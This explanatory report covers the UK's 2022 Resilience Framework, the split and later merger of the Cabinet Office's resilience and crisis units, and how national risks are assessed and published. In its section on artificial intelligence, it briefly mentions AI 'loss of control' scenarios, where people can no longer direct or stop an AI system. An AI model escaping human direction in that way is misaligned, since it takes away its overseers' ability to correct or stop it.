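# The UK Government Resilience Framework of 2022 and the Cabinet Office Resilience Directorate

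## What was the Resilience Framework, and what did it promise?

The UK Government Resilience Framework is a policy paper that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published on 19 December 2022. It set out a plan to 2030 for preparing the United Kingdom for all kinds of emergencies, from floods and power cuts to pandemics and terrorist attacks. Ministers gave the job of carrying it out to a new Resilience Directorate in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In July 2025, the Labour government that followed published its own plan, the UK Government Resilience Action Plan, which now sets policy.

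The government used "resilience" to mean an ability to "withstand or quickly recover from a difficult situation", and also to deal with risks before they turn into emergencies. The preventive part was new. In a short history at the back of the paper, the government traced British practice from wartime civil defence, through the all-hazards emergency planning of the 1980s, to the networked "resilience" approach of the early 2000s, and conceded that none of these had tackled problems at source.

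### The system before 2022

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 is the basis of British emergency planning. It is still in force, although the UK Government (2026) has asked for views ahead of a review. Part 1 sorts local organisations into two groups. Category 1 responders, such as the police, fire and ambulance services, councils and some NHS bodies, must plan for emergencies and carry out those plans. Category 2 responders, such as electricity networks, water companies, railways and airports, must cooperate and share information. Part 2 lets ministers make temporary laws in the most serious emergencies without first seeking Parliament's approval.

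Responders in England plan together in 38 local resilience forums, one for each area. Each forum is a partnership, and for years its small secretariat relied on voluntary contributions from its members, often office space and computers. In late 2021 central government agreed to add £22 million over three years, or about £190,000 a year for each forum. In an emergency, any member can call a strategic coordinating group, usually chaired by a police officer, to run the local response, and most incidents are not escalated beyond it.

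For larger emergencies, the ministry responsible for the risk is the lead government department. It must plan for the emergency, respond to it and lead the recovery. If the effects spread across several ministries, the Cabinet Office steps in, and ministers and senior officials meet in the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, known as COBR. Until 2022 the Civil Contingencies Secretariat ran the Cabinet Office's part in this.

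The government uses the National Security Risk Assessment to decide what to plan for. In this classified document, officials compare the most serious risks by likelihood and impact. The National Risk Register is its public version. Before the Framework, officials looked only two years ahead for most risks. They also used the same process to assess acute risks (discrete events such as floods or terrorist attacks) and chronic risks (gradual harms such as antimicrobial resistance).

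For a pandemic, for example, officials enter the risk in the classified assessment, and the health department, which is responsible for that risk, draws up national plans. Local forums use the assessment and the public register to write plans for their own areas. Once people fall ill, hospitals, councils and police forces manage the consequences locally while the health department leads nationally. If schools close and food deliveries are disrupted, ministers meet in COBR, advised by a Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies that the government assembles. Ministers could use Part 2 of the Act, but governments treat it as a last resort, and in 2020 Parliament passed a separate coronavirus law instead. A local group, normally set up by the council, manages recovery with guidance from the health department.

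The UK Government admitted in the Framework that it had understood the risk of pandemic flu but had treated it as a health emergency, and so had done little planning outside the health sector. In 2020 it improvised on a very large scale. The civil service put the equivalent of 40,000 full-time staff on Covid-19 work, and paused or cancelled other programmes to do so. About 34,000 members of the armed forces, roughly a fifth of the total, also helped with the response.

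It was also sometimes unclear who was responsible for resilience at the top of government. In 2022 a parliamentary committee asked Michael Ellis, the Cabinet Office minister who led on the subject, to give evidence on how national infrastructure would cope with climate change. Civil Service World's *MPs warn of 'major hole at centre of government'* reports that Ellis refused, saying he was only the "convening" minister.

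### From a promised strategy to a framework

The Framework grew out of a promise the government made in March 2021 to write a national resilience strategy. It made the promise in the Integrated Review, which covered security, defence, development and foreign policy. Penny Mordaunt, then Paymaster General, opened a public call for evidence on 13 July 2021 and received almost 400 submissions, including from insurers, charities, universities, fire services and local forums. Officials also consulted more than 1,000 people and organisations at events and held separate talks with the English forums.

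Parliament was also pressing the government. In 2021 the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a group of senior MPs and peers, complained to Boris Johnson about the lack of planning for Covid-19. It also objected, HSToday reported, that the government had relied on ad hoc arrangements in both the pandemic and the withdrawal from Afghanistan. In December a House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*. The committee had asked whether the government had a reliable system for managing risks that could adapt to extreme or wholly unforeseen ones, according to a summary by the business network Resilience First (2021). Its recommendations included an independent national resilience institute. The government accepted many of the recommendations, rejected two, and pointed to "the forthcoming National Resilience Strategy" as part of the answer.

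Ministers were still using the word "strategy" in a 2022 written answer (Parallel Parliament), but the government published a "framework" that December. Oliver Dowden, the Cabinet Office minister who published it, told the Commons that it delivered on the 2021 commitment (Dowden, 2022, *2022 Statement on the Publication of Resilience Framework*).

### What the government promised

The paper is based on three principles. Everyone involved should share an understanding of the risks. Government should prevent and prepare for emergencies where it can, rather than only respond to them. Resilience is a "whole of society" endeavour, in which businesses, charities, communities and households share the work with the state.

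The case for prevention was partly financial. The UK Government cited a figure from the Environment Agency, the public body for flood defence in England, that every £1 spent advising on flood risk in planning applications had saved £12 in later damage. Its example of foot-and-mouth disease is weaker evidence for prevention. The disease cost about £8 billion in 2001 and £150 million in 2007, but the government itself attributed the difference to better response arrangements, so the comparison supports good crisis management at least as much as prevention.

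The government arranged its promises under six themes and gave them three timescales. An annex gathers them in one place:

| Theme | Already under way | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | Refresh the National Security Risk Assessment; create a Head of Resilience | Clarify who is responsible for each national risk; survey the public every year; make an annual statement to Parliament; build a measure of social vulnerability | Develop proposals for clearer communication about risk |
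| Responsibilities and accountability | Create a standing resilience function in government | Extend standards and assurance in the public sector; pilot reform of local resilience forums | Reform the forums across England |
| Partnerships | Continue international cooperation | Enlarge the expert groups that advise on the risk assessment | Introduce private-sector standards; give businesses better guidance; set common standards for critical infrastructure; review regulation |
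| Communities | Deepen ties with the voluntary sector in England | Give forums better guidance on vulnerable groups | – |
| Investment | – | – | Coordinate government investment; consider how to fund forums that take on more duties; advise households and community groups |
| Skills | – | Open a UK Resilience Academy; create a training pathway; revive the National Exercising Programme | – |
| Number of actions | 5 | 11 | 9 |

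The main text refers to 12 commitments due by 2025 and directs the reader to this annex, but the annex and the lists at the head of the chapters contain only 11. The government did not explain the difference. One candidate for the twelfth is a risk-focused sub-group of the UK Resilience Forum, a national advisory body. Ministers committed to setting it up in the main text, but the annex lists it only as something that the enlargement of the expert groups "may include".

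Some promises are also much firmer than others. An outsider can check whether ministers have made a statement to Parliament or opened an academy, but it is much harder to tell when they have "strengthened" a partnership. Several of the 2030 items commit ministers only to consider something. In the chapter on risk, the government said it would make its communications more relevant and accessible by 2030, but in the annex it promised only to develop proposals for doing so.

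Businesses could expect guidance and voluntary standards, with regulation in reserve for the highest-priority sectors and risks. The same approach applied even to critical national infrastructure, the sites and networks whose loss would have major effects on the whole country, though many of its operators were already regulated. The government set itself no deadline before 2030 for its commitments on funding. It could hardly have set an earlier one, because it said it still had to agree a working definition of "resilience activities and capabilities", map the ones it had, and find out what departments were spending on them.

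The Framework's actions apply mainly to England and to matters reserved to the UK government, because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run much of their own emergency planning. The reform of local forums, for instance, covers only England, while the academy is open to everyone. Responsibilities can overlap in practice. Energy policy is reserved and schools are devolved, so a power failure that closes schools in Glasgow involves both the UK and Scottish governments. The Framework dealt with the arrangements common to all dangers, so plans for particular ones, such as cyber attacks or climate change, were in separate strategies.

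### First reactions

Two days after the Framework was published, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that studies extreme risks, called it "a welcome first step" in *Response to the UK Government's National Resilience Framework* (Ginns and Dannreuther, 2022). The think tank liked the new posts and bodies, the revival of national exercises, the promise of a clear owner for every risk, and the move to a five-year outlook for some risks.

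They also named six areas for further work, putting risk governance first. They wanted a Government Chief Risk Officer to oversee departments, which both owned risks and judged how well they were handling them. They asked for a proper analysis of vulnerabilities and could not see where the money for closing gaps would come from. For chronic catastrophic risks, they thought a five-year outlook was far too short and proposed 15 to 25 years. They also wanted more attention to extreme risks from artificial intelligence, climate and biological threats, more emphasis on adapting after a shock instead of merely "bouncing back", and a British push for an international forum on extreme global risks.

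Lord Harris of Haringey chaired the National Preparedness Commission, an independent body that campaigns for better planning. In a Lords debate in January 2023, he called the annual statement sensible but feared that it would become formulaic, and asked for both Houses to debate it every year (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy took evidence that March and published the transcript as *UK Resilience* (2023). Its chair, Margaret Beckett, asked whether having a framework instead of a strategy meant less ambition. Harris thought a framework was something less than a strategy, because a strategy implies deliverables that outsiders can measure, but he cared more about whether a senior minister would drive the work. Elisabeth Braw of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, found nothing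 objectionable in the framework but said it left out ordinary citizens almost completely. Rois Ni Thuama, a specialist in cyber governance, doubted that 2025 was realistic. She said only 38% of 371 government web domains met the minimum cybersecurity standard that the government had set its own departments five years earlier.

The committee wrote to Dowden, by then Deputy Prime Minister, about its concerns on 14 June (*Correspondence to the Deputy Prime Minister*, 2023), and he replied on 10 July (*Response from the Deputy Prime Minister*, 2023). Hall (2023), a former head of Resilience First, quotes from both and compares them.

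The committee reported "witness concerns" that the title suggested resilience had slipped down the government's priorities. Dowden replied that resilience was a priority and that "National Resilience Strategy" had only been a holding title, which the Cabinet Office changed to reflect the paper's focus on structures and capabilities. This is not wholly convincing, because officials had said the Framework set out "a new strategy" on the day it came out, in the UK Government's *Government to strengthen national resilience* (2022). In November 2026 a Lords committee was still asking for a single strategy with measurable objectives, in the National Resilience Committee's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).

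The committee's more important complaint in the same passage was that the government had not agreed on a definition of resilience activities or mapped its existing capabilities. Nobody can add up what departments spend on resilience without an agreed definition, or see which risks the country is least equipped to meet until its capabilities are mapped. In the answer that Hall quotes, Dowden defended the change of title and said that partners had received the paper well, but he did not address the missing definition or map.

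When asked how it would communicate with the public before the next crisis, the government cited the planned annual survey and Emergency Alerts, its new system for sending warnings to mobile phones. Hall objected that these were messages from central government, with no way for communities and businesses to reply.

The two sides disagreed most plainly about the "three lines of defence", a model common in large companies. One group owns a risk, another with separate authority oversees the owners, and independent reviewers check both. James Ginns, co-author of the think tank's response, had told the committee that for a new pathogen, for example, someone outside the responsible department should oversee its work, and outside experts answerable to Parliament should scrutinise them both. The committee asked why the government had not adopted the model. Dowden answered that preparing for risks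 to a whole nation differs materially from managing a company's risks, and that the system would still be based on lead departments, with "support and challenge" from the Cabinet Office. That may be a fair account of how governments and companies differ, but it does not justify letting a department assess its own plans. Before Covid-19, a single department's plans had left out most of the economy.

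## Why was the Civil Contingencies Secretariat split, and why was the split reversed?

In the summer of 2022 the Cabinet Office split its Civil Contingencies Secretariat in two. A new Resilience Directorate took over prevention and long-term preparation, and a COBR Unit took over crisis response. The Resilience Directorate, which would carry out the Framework, already existed when Dowden published it. Three years after the split, the Cabinet Office merged the two units as the COBR Directorate.

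### The split of 2022

The government founded the Secretariat in 2001, after fuel protests, widespread flooding and foot-and-mouth disease convinced it that it needed a permanent team for nationwide emergencies. Alex Chisholm (2023), then the Cabinet Office's top civil servant, described its work in evidence to the public inquiry into the pandemic. The team watched for problems that might arise in the next six months and assessed risks over five years. It also oversaw the Civil Contingencies Act, managed a training college in North Yorkshire, and ran COBR in a crisis. From 2010 it sat in the National Security Secretariat, the part of the Cabinet Office that serves the National Security Council, where ministers discuss defence, security and foreign affairs.

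Katharine Hammond, the Secretariat's director from 2016 to 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the Secretariat was principally a "co-ordinating" body. It was not in charge of how other departments prepared. According to the inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, the centre of government had long given more time and resources to malicious threats, such as terrorism, than to hazards, such as floods and disease. Hammond thought this was because threats could seem more alarming and easier to prevent.

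Officials attributed the split to risks that were becoming, in Chisholm's words, "more complex, interconnected and demanding". The Emergency Planning College, which the Secretariat managed, said that recent emergencies had pushed the existing arrangements to their limits and that the government needed people who would "get upstream" of risks by designing resilience into policy. Kit Malthouse, the minister in charge, promised a dedicated team "helping to future-proof us from harm".

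None of them quite spelled out the practical argument that a team dealing with this week's flood always has a good reason to put off work on the next pandemic. Chisholm did say that the Secretariat's structure had always been flexible enough to respond to live crises, and in a small team that flexibility is likely to mean taking people off longer-term work.

Sources give different dates for the split. Chisholm put it in July 2022. Malthouse announced it on a visit to the Met Office on 15 August, and the trade publication CIR Magazine covered the announcement in *Govt announces new measures to bolster resilience*. The Cabinet Office said in a later job advert that the Directorate "formed in September 2022". These are probably the dates of the decision, the announcement and the formal start.

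In August the college called the new body the National Resilience Framework Team and said it was part of a new Planning and Analysis Secretariat. By January 2023 it had moved to the Economic and Domestic Secretariat, which helps ministers agree on domestic policy, and Chisholm was calling it the Resilience Directorate.

That location made sense for prevention, since decisions about housing, hospitals and power supplies strongly affect how badly an emergency hurts people. The COBR Unit stayed in the National Security Secretariat, where it led the response to acute emergencies at home and abroad, whether deliberate or not, and worked to improve crisis management across government. But the heads of the two secretariats now reported separately to the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, so on paper nobody below that level was in charge of both.

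### The Directorate, its head and its ministers

In a parliamentary answer in 2023, the Cabinet Office said that the Resilience Directorate had about 65 staff under a director. They worked in five teams:

- critical systems and sectors
- national risks
- training and exercising
- legislation and capabilities
- strategy and planning

A few of the 65 worked at the Emergency Planning College, for which the Directorate was now responsible. The Cabinet Office gave no staff figures in that answer for the COBR Unit or the old Secretariat, so it is hard to tell whether prevention had gained staff or only separate management.

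With the Framework, ministers added a Head of Resilience. Markson (2022), in *Government to create new head of resilience role*, reported that the holder would guide best practice, set guidance and encourage departments to follow standards. Departments would keep responsibility for their own risks. The role was much weaker than the chief risk officer the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had wanted. The Head of Resilience could advise a ministry to improve a poor plan, but would need ministers to require it.

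Ministers were not well organised to press for work on resilience before the pandemic. David Cameron had created a sub-committee of the National Security Council for threats, hazards, resilience and contingencies, and put a senior colleague, Oliver Letwin, in charge. The sub-committee last met in February 2017, and the government removed it from the committee structure in July 2019. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that, as a result, no group of ministers was overseeing this work across government when Covid-19 arrived.

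In the Framework, the government announced a replacement, the National Security Ministers (Resilience) sub-committee. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister, chaired it, and its members included the Chancellor of the Exchequer and the home and defence secretaries. Dowden told the Inquiry that, unlike Cameron's committee, it would consider how to stop risks from materialising. The health secretary was not a member, which is surprising so soon after a pandemic, and the Inquiry recommended adding them.

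In July 2024, the month Labour took office, the new prime minister, Keir Starmer, set up the National Security Council (Resilience). It appears to have replaced the 2022 sub-committee. The Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster again chaired it, and the UK Government (2025) described it as the "single ministerial committee" overseeing medium- and long-term resilience. The Inquiry, which reported that same month, recommended that the prime minister or deputy prime minister chair such a committee. The government did not change the chair and marked the recommendation as closed.

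### Who owns a risk?

The split and the new committee did not change the lead-department model. The government had promised in the Framework to clarify by 2025 who owned each risk. In August 2023 the Cabinet Office published *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, which lists more than 40 types of emergency and names a lead for each stage, from identifying the risk to recovering from the damage.

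The environment department leads on preparation and response for a flood in England, and the department for local government leads on recovery. For a severe storm, the lead depends on what the storm damages. The transport department deals with blocked railways and the energy department with power cuts. The Cabinet Office coordinates from the start if it expects effects across several sectors.

Councils and companies could use the list to find the lead department for a risk. But for infectious disease in England, the health department led at every stage, the same arrangement under which the rest of government had done so little planning before 2020. For the risks with the highest impact, the Cabinet Office promised only to "consider how it could support" the lead departments.

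The Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, recommended a more radical change, which was to abolish the lead-department model for preparing for "whole-system civil emergencies", those that involve every level of government and the whole of society. The transport department can reasonably take responsibility for rail accidents because they are mainly a transport problem, but no single ministry can do the same for a pandemic.

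The Inquiry concluded that only the Cabinet Office, acting with the prime minister's authority, could take charge. This was partly because a ministry has its ordinary business to run, but mostly because it lacks authority over other departments. If health officials decided that the country needed disease-control facilities at the border, for example, they would have to direct the Home Office to build them. The foreign and trade departments might have reasonable objections, and the Treasury might balk at the cost if the plan also required large payments to people and businesses. The health department cannot settle these disputes, and it is not well placed to coordinate with the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

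This view had some support inside government. An official review from February 2022, quoted by the Inquiry, found that the model could "stall" in novel crises. Departments were sometimes reluctant to take responsibility, and the Cabinet Office was sometimes reluctant to give it up. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, had told the Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the health department early in the pandemic, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

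In its January 2025 reply, the government agreed that the Cabinet Office should do more but kept the model. Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, reported that the government also declined to create an independent statutory body for preparedness, which Hallett had called the most important of the ten recommendations.

That July, the UK Government explained that it was keeping the model because departments have the expertise, tools and working relationships with their sectors, and because a second set of planners at the centre would leave people unsure whom to deal with. It gave the example of a national power cut, in which the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, other departments would look after hospitals and schools, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate the response.

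This is a good argument about response, but the Inquiry's recommendation was about preparation, when nothing is yet urgent and departments have more room to disagree about who should pay. For that stage, the government answered that the Cabinet Office now "co-leads" every whole-system risk. It co-chairs several boards that examine departments' plans and can take problems to ministers. It has also written internal plans that set out when it would take over the response to each catastrophic risk.

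The Cabinet Office set out its larger role in the *Amber Book* (2025), the first revision of the government's crisis handbook since 2013. The handbook keeps the usual escalation from local responders to a lead department and then to COBR. Markson (2025), in *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*, described the new chain of command for the gravest cases, led by the prime minister or a minister with delegated authority. One senior official acts as principal adviser and must make sure that decisions are timely and coordinated. If it is unclear who that official is, the Cabinet Secretary does the job until someone else takes it on. The lead department still deals with the primary impact.

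The government had promised a fuller statement of departments' duties by the end of 2025, but published the Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (2026) on 26 November 2026. The 79-page document covers what a lead department should do at each stage of an emergency, what other departments are expected to do for it, and the Cabinet Office's role. Departments are to use it for "self-assessment and assurance", although critics of the Framework had already objected to self-assessment. However, the government has also committed to having panels of outside experts examine its plans for whole-system risks, and it ran a pilot in December 2025.

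### The merger of 2025

In the same January 2025 reply, the UK Government listed the creation of the COBR Unit and the Resilience Directorate among its key improvements since the pandemic. It merged them before the end of the year. The merger seems to have happened between 28 April, when the COBR Unit issued the Amber Book under its own name, and 28 November, by which time the Cabinet Office's *Resilience Guidance and Doctrine* (2025) gave responsibility for all such guidance to a "COBR Directorate".

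A parliamentary question soon followed about who would implement the Resilience Action Plan now that the Cabinet Office had decided to "disband" the Resilience Directorate. Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Emergencies*, replied for the Cabinet Office on 13 January that the COBR Directorate was responsible for coordinating resilience, planning and crisis management. He justified the merger by saying that all phases of crisis management would now report to a single director and that the change fitted the department's vision of a "specialist, smaller and more strategic centre". In July 2026 the UK Government added that the new body supported "a pivot to practical delivery".

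Only the first of these arguments is about emergencies. A wish for a smaller Cabinet Office could justify merging almost any two of its teams, and "practical delivery" could describe the aim of either structure. Jarvis did not say that the split had failed, or how many posts the merger would save.

The merged body took its name, and apparently its director, from the crisis side. Roger Hargreaves was running the COBR Unit in January 2023. He told a Lords committee on 16 July 2026 that he was responsible for delivering the review of the Civil Contingencies Act, and he was also helping to prepare a campaign on household preparedness. One of the Resilience Directorate's five teams had handled legislation.

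The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026) from that hearing lists him as "Director, Civil Contingencies Secretariat". The Cabinet Office may have gone back to the old name, but neither witness had yet had a chance to correct the transcript, and the government's own report that month still referred to the COBR Directorate.

### Which arrangement worked better?

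The best case for the split is that it protected time for prevention. In the year before its July 2026 report, the government used its crisis machinery for drought and heatwaves, two attacks in Manchester and London, three named storms, a meningitis outbreak in Kent, a hantavirus outbreak on a ship, and the effects of war in the Middle East. A director responsible for all of that will struggle to find time for long-term risks. Between 2022 and 2025, a separate director and about 65 staff worked mainly on those risks.

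One argument for a single director is that it is hard to say where preparation ends and response begins. The Cabinet Office's Amber Book describes "rising tide" crises, which give days, weeks or even months of warning, such as a new disease spreading abroad. Under the split, one body could plan for such an outbreak and another, in a different secretariat, could take over once it became an emergency. The people who had worked on the plans might then not be the people who had to use them. A single director can decide when to move from planning to response, reassign staff, and make sure that plans are improved after problems in a response.

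There is little evidence to decide between the arguments for the split and the merger. The Inquiry was well placed to judge the split but did not do so in its account of central government. It said that reorganisations can undermine preparedness when they keep moving ministers and officials around existing institutions, and that it was "reluctant to recommend yet another change". It also wanted fewer bodies with more clearly defined roles. Supporters of the merger can cite the preference for fewer bodies, while supporters of the split can cite the preference for clearer roles. The warning about reorganisation applies to both changes, since the Cabinet Office went from one body to two and back to one in little more than three years.

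The publication record at best suggests that crises crowded out longer-term work. The government published the list of risk owners within about a year of the split, well ahead of the 2025 deadline. It published the expectations for lead departments almost eleven months late, after the merger. Crowding out could explain that delay, but the second document was a much bigger job and may have been late for other reasons. Preparation also continued, and in the autumn of 2025 the government held the largest pandemic exercise in the country's history.

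At the July 2026 hearing the committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, said that several witnesses thought the system was heavy on response and recovery and light on planning. Angela Eagle, the security minister, called the structure "reasonably sound" and said she "would not get too hung up on structures". She did not want to copy countries that have a separate national emergency structure, because such a body would have to prepare for everything without specialist knowledge. A peer raised a proposal for a lead national agency, which had come from the National Fire Chiefs Council's resilience lead. Eagle replied that the Cabinet Office already had the expertise and that coordination was its job. Hargreaves argued that resilience has to follow the way the country is ordinarily run, or officials will treat it as somebody else's task. The complaint about too little planning cannot be blamed on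 the merger, because much the same worry had led to the split.

The old Secretariat's record during Covid-19 is limited evidence against the merger. It combined planning and response for 21 years and was in place when the pandemic arrived, but the failures that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry described were mostly that plans assumed influenza, departments worked separately, a ministerial committee had stopped meeting, and the Secretariat could not give other departments orders. Neither the split nor the merger changed that lack of power. The Cabinet Office's shared leadership of whole-system risks is more directly relevant to the problem, but its effectiveness will depend on what happens when a ministry refuses to pay for a precaution that the Cabinet Office thinks is needed.

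## Did the government become more open about risk?

The government now publishes much more about the emergencies it expects than before the Framework, but still very little about how well prepared it is. It greatly improved the National Risk Register, but its survey of the public was late, and its annual statements to Parliament mainly list what departments have done.

### How officials assess a risk

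Officials first ask experts inside and outside government which risks belong in the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government explained in its 2023 update on the Framework that it wants a representative set of risks rather than a complete list, because different emergencies often have the same consequences. For example, a hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or a cyber attack caused the power cut.

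The department that owns a risk then writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible once officials have ruled out very unlikely extremes. For example, the river flooding scenario in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Its pandemic scenario is an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill.

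The department scores its scenario from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, and a 5 means a chance above 25%. The impact score depends on the most severe effects across seven areas: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. A pandemic scores 4 for likelihood, meaning a 5% to 25% chance within five years, and 5 ("catastrophic") for impact.

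Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the department's work. The panels include people from industry, charities, universities and local services. Their scrutiny matters because departments score their own risks, and a badly chosen scenario leads to bad plans, as the reliance on influenza before Covid-19 showed. According to the UK Government, officials now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread: through the air, by touch, in food or water, through carriers such as mosquitoes and ticks, and through sex or blood.

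### What changed after 2022

The Cabinet Office overhauled this method with the help of the Royal Academy of Engineering. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* reports that a Sheffield researcher led the academy's review. The government promised to look further ahead, use more than one scenario for some risks, treat chronic risks separately and update the assessment more often.

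Officials now look five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, but have kept the old two-year outlook for malicious threats, which can change much faster. Both kinds of risk appear on the same chart, but their likelihood scores are not directly comparable because they cover different periods. If a flood and a cyber attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any one year, the flood has a nearly 10% chance over five years and scores 4 for likelihood, while the attack has about a 4% chance over two years and scores 3. The UK Government said in the Framework that it would look for the best way to show different timescales on one chart, but the 2026 guide uses the same five bands for both kinds of risk.

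The government has partly kept its promise to use several scenarios where different versions of a risk need different plans. The 2026 register has eight "linked scenarios" among its 95 entries, and flooding from the sea, rivers and surface water has separate entries. But in July 2026 the government was still reviewing its method to "consider multiple risk-scenarios", and it will not start applying the results until 2027.

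By December 2023, officials could revise a single risk in the classified assessment when they needed to, and by 2026 they were revising risks on a rolling basis. The public register still comes out in separate editions. A council or company using it may therefore be working from scores that officials have already changed.

The work on chronic risks took longer than planned. The government set up a process for identifying them in 2023 and promised more detail in 2024, but did not publish its *Chronic risks analysis* until 8 July 2025. The analysis covers 26 risks under seven themes, including technology, the environment and the economy. Officials assess these risks by a separate method, but whenever a department updates its assessment of an acute risk, it must show how chronic risks could make it worse.

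### Artificial intelligence as an example

In the Framework's foreword and its chapter on risk, ministers referred to "rapid technological change" but did not name artificial intelligence as a danger. They mentioned machine learning only as a tool that might help the National Situation Centre, the Cabinet Office's data hub for crises. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) asked for more attention to extreme risks from AI, and noted that the Cabinet Office had called for this when it began the work.

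Ministers soon gave AI more attention. In the 2023 update, the UK Government listed the threats from AI systems among the country's longer-term challenges and said chronic risks such as AI could make acute ones worse. According to *Chronic risk in a digital age*, by the defence company BAE Systems, the 2025 analysis includes "Impacts from use and capability of Artificial Intelligence" as one of four risks under technology and cyber security.

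Cyber attacks show the difference between acute and chronic risks most clearly. An attack on a water company is an acute risk because it happens at a particular time, and officials can write a scenario for it and score it. The spread of AI tools that make such attacks faster and easier to launch is a chronic risk. In July 2026 the UK Government also described gradual threats from AI to jobs and social trust, including realistic "deepfakes" that spread false news and could divide communities.

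A loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, fits less neatly into the category of chronic risk because it could happen suddenly. In February 2026 Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, answered a parliamentary question about including such scenarios in the next national register. He replied that the existing edition referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the science and technology department had a separate AI risk register that covered loss of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not say whether the scenarios would move to the national register. In the July 2026 guide, officials described no loss-of-control scenario among the new risks and still gave AI as an example of a chronic risk. If the scenarios remain only in the science department's register, a local emergency planner using the national one will find no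 estimate of their likelihood or impact.

### The National Risk Register

The government first published a National Risk Register in 2008. The edition of 3 August 2023 was the first to match the classified assessment in structure, content and method, according to the Cabinet Office. Officials also declassified more information than ever. They added a measure of impact, the effect on the government's own ability to deliver services, and revised others after Covid-19. The government called this register its "most transparent ever", which seems fair. CLTR praised its transparency and the longer outlook for non-malicious risks, but wanted the government to engage the wider public too, perhaps through an interactive online survey.

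The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) has sections on expert challenge, chronic risks and people who could be vulnerable in a crisis. The next edition, published on 14 July 2026, has seven new risks, according to Defence Online (2026). They include a cyber attack on water infrastructure, interference in the democratic process, and "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024. Officials removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies because the UK had reduced its dependence on them. They also raised the impact score for a loss of drinking water to catastrophic, after further analysis showed that it would disrupt essential services much more than expected. The 2026 edition also has more information about response capabilities and which people an emergency would hurt most.

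Officials still leave out some information to protect national security or commercial confidentiality, and they do not list some highly sensitive risks individually. The chart in the 2026 guide plots only 73 entries for the stated total of 95 risks, so 22 risks have no separate score there. Officials have probably grouped related threats, such as different kinds of cyber attack, under a single number.

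The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) lists emergency planners, businesses and charities as its intended readers, while the government directs households to its Prepare website. A more detailed register may therefore do little to inform the general public. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) found that people did not have a full picture of hostile acts by Russia, China and Iran that fall short of war, such as cyber attacks, violence by proxies and threats to undersea cables. Harding (2026), in *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'*, reported criticism that the government was "squeamish" about telling the public of threats.

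Angela Eagle, the security minister, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in July that the government wanted to give people practical advice without frightening them. At the same hearing, according to the transcript, Roger Hargreaves of the Cabinet Office described research for a planned public campaign. Officials had expected people to prefer hearing about preparedness from someone other than the government, but those they spoke to clearly wanted to hear from the government. This suggests that people would listen if ministers told them more, though it does not show how much they want to know about hostile states.

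### The public survey

The government wanted its annual survey to show what people already knew about risks, so that it could design its messages accordingly. In December 2023 it said it would publish the first results in 2024, but it did not do so until July 2025. The Cabinet Office scheduled the second set for 19 August 2026 (UK Government, *UK public survey of risk perception, resilience and preparedness*, 2026).

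The survey covers how likely and how serious people think different emergencies are, what they have done to prepare, and whom they consider responsible. The delay left ministers without results for the first two and a half years of the Framework. The Cabinet Office calls the results "official statistics in development", a label for figures whose methods statisticians are still testing and improving.

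### The annual statements to Parliament

The UK Government promised that each annual statement would cover current risks, the government's performance on resilience and the state of preparedness. Ministers have made two statements under that name. They made a third in 2025 to launch a new policy.

| Date | Minister | What the minister presented |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2023 | Oliver Dowden, Deputy Prime Minister | The first annual statement and the 2023 Implementation Update |
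| 8 July 2025 | Pat McFadden, Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster | The Resilience Action Plan, the Chronic Risks Analysis and progress reports on biological security and the Covid-19 Inquiry |
| 14 July 2026 | Darren Jones, Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister | An annual statement, a new National Risk Register and progress reports on the Action Plan and biological security |

The government does not seem to have made an annual statement in 2024. Labour came to power that July, and McFadden announced a resilience review to the Commons the same month. When he presented the Action Plan a year later, the UK Government said it was the result of that review.

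The 2023 update was fairly informative about risks. Officials reviewed the year's emergencies, including a fault in the 999 phone system, the failure of an air traffic control system and the evacuation of more than 2,000 people from Sudan. They also named the main concerns for the coming winter, such as flooding, avian flu and strikes. But in his *Deputy Prime Minister annual Resilience Statement*, Dowden mostly cited new structures, strategies, publications and funding as evidence of "considerable progress".

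The update reported few actual results. One was that flood schemes had better protected about 60,000 properties in two years, which is only about 1% of the 6.3 million properties in England that the government now counts as at risk of flooding.

The 2026 statement has the same weakness. The written version, in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), gives the number of risks in the new register, announces future strategies and a home defence exercise, and lists spending on biological security. It counts holding Pegasus, the 2025 pandemic exercise, as progress, but a report on what the exercise revealed was not due until the winter of 2026.

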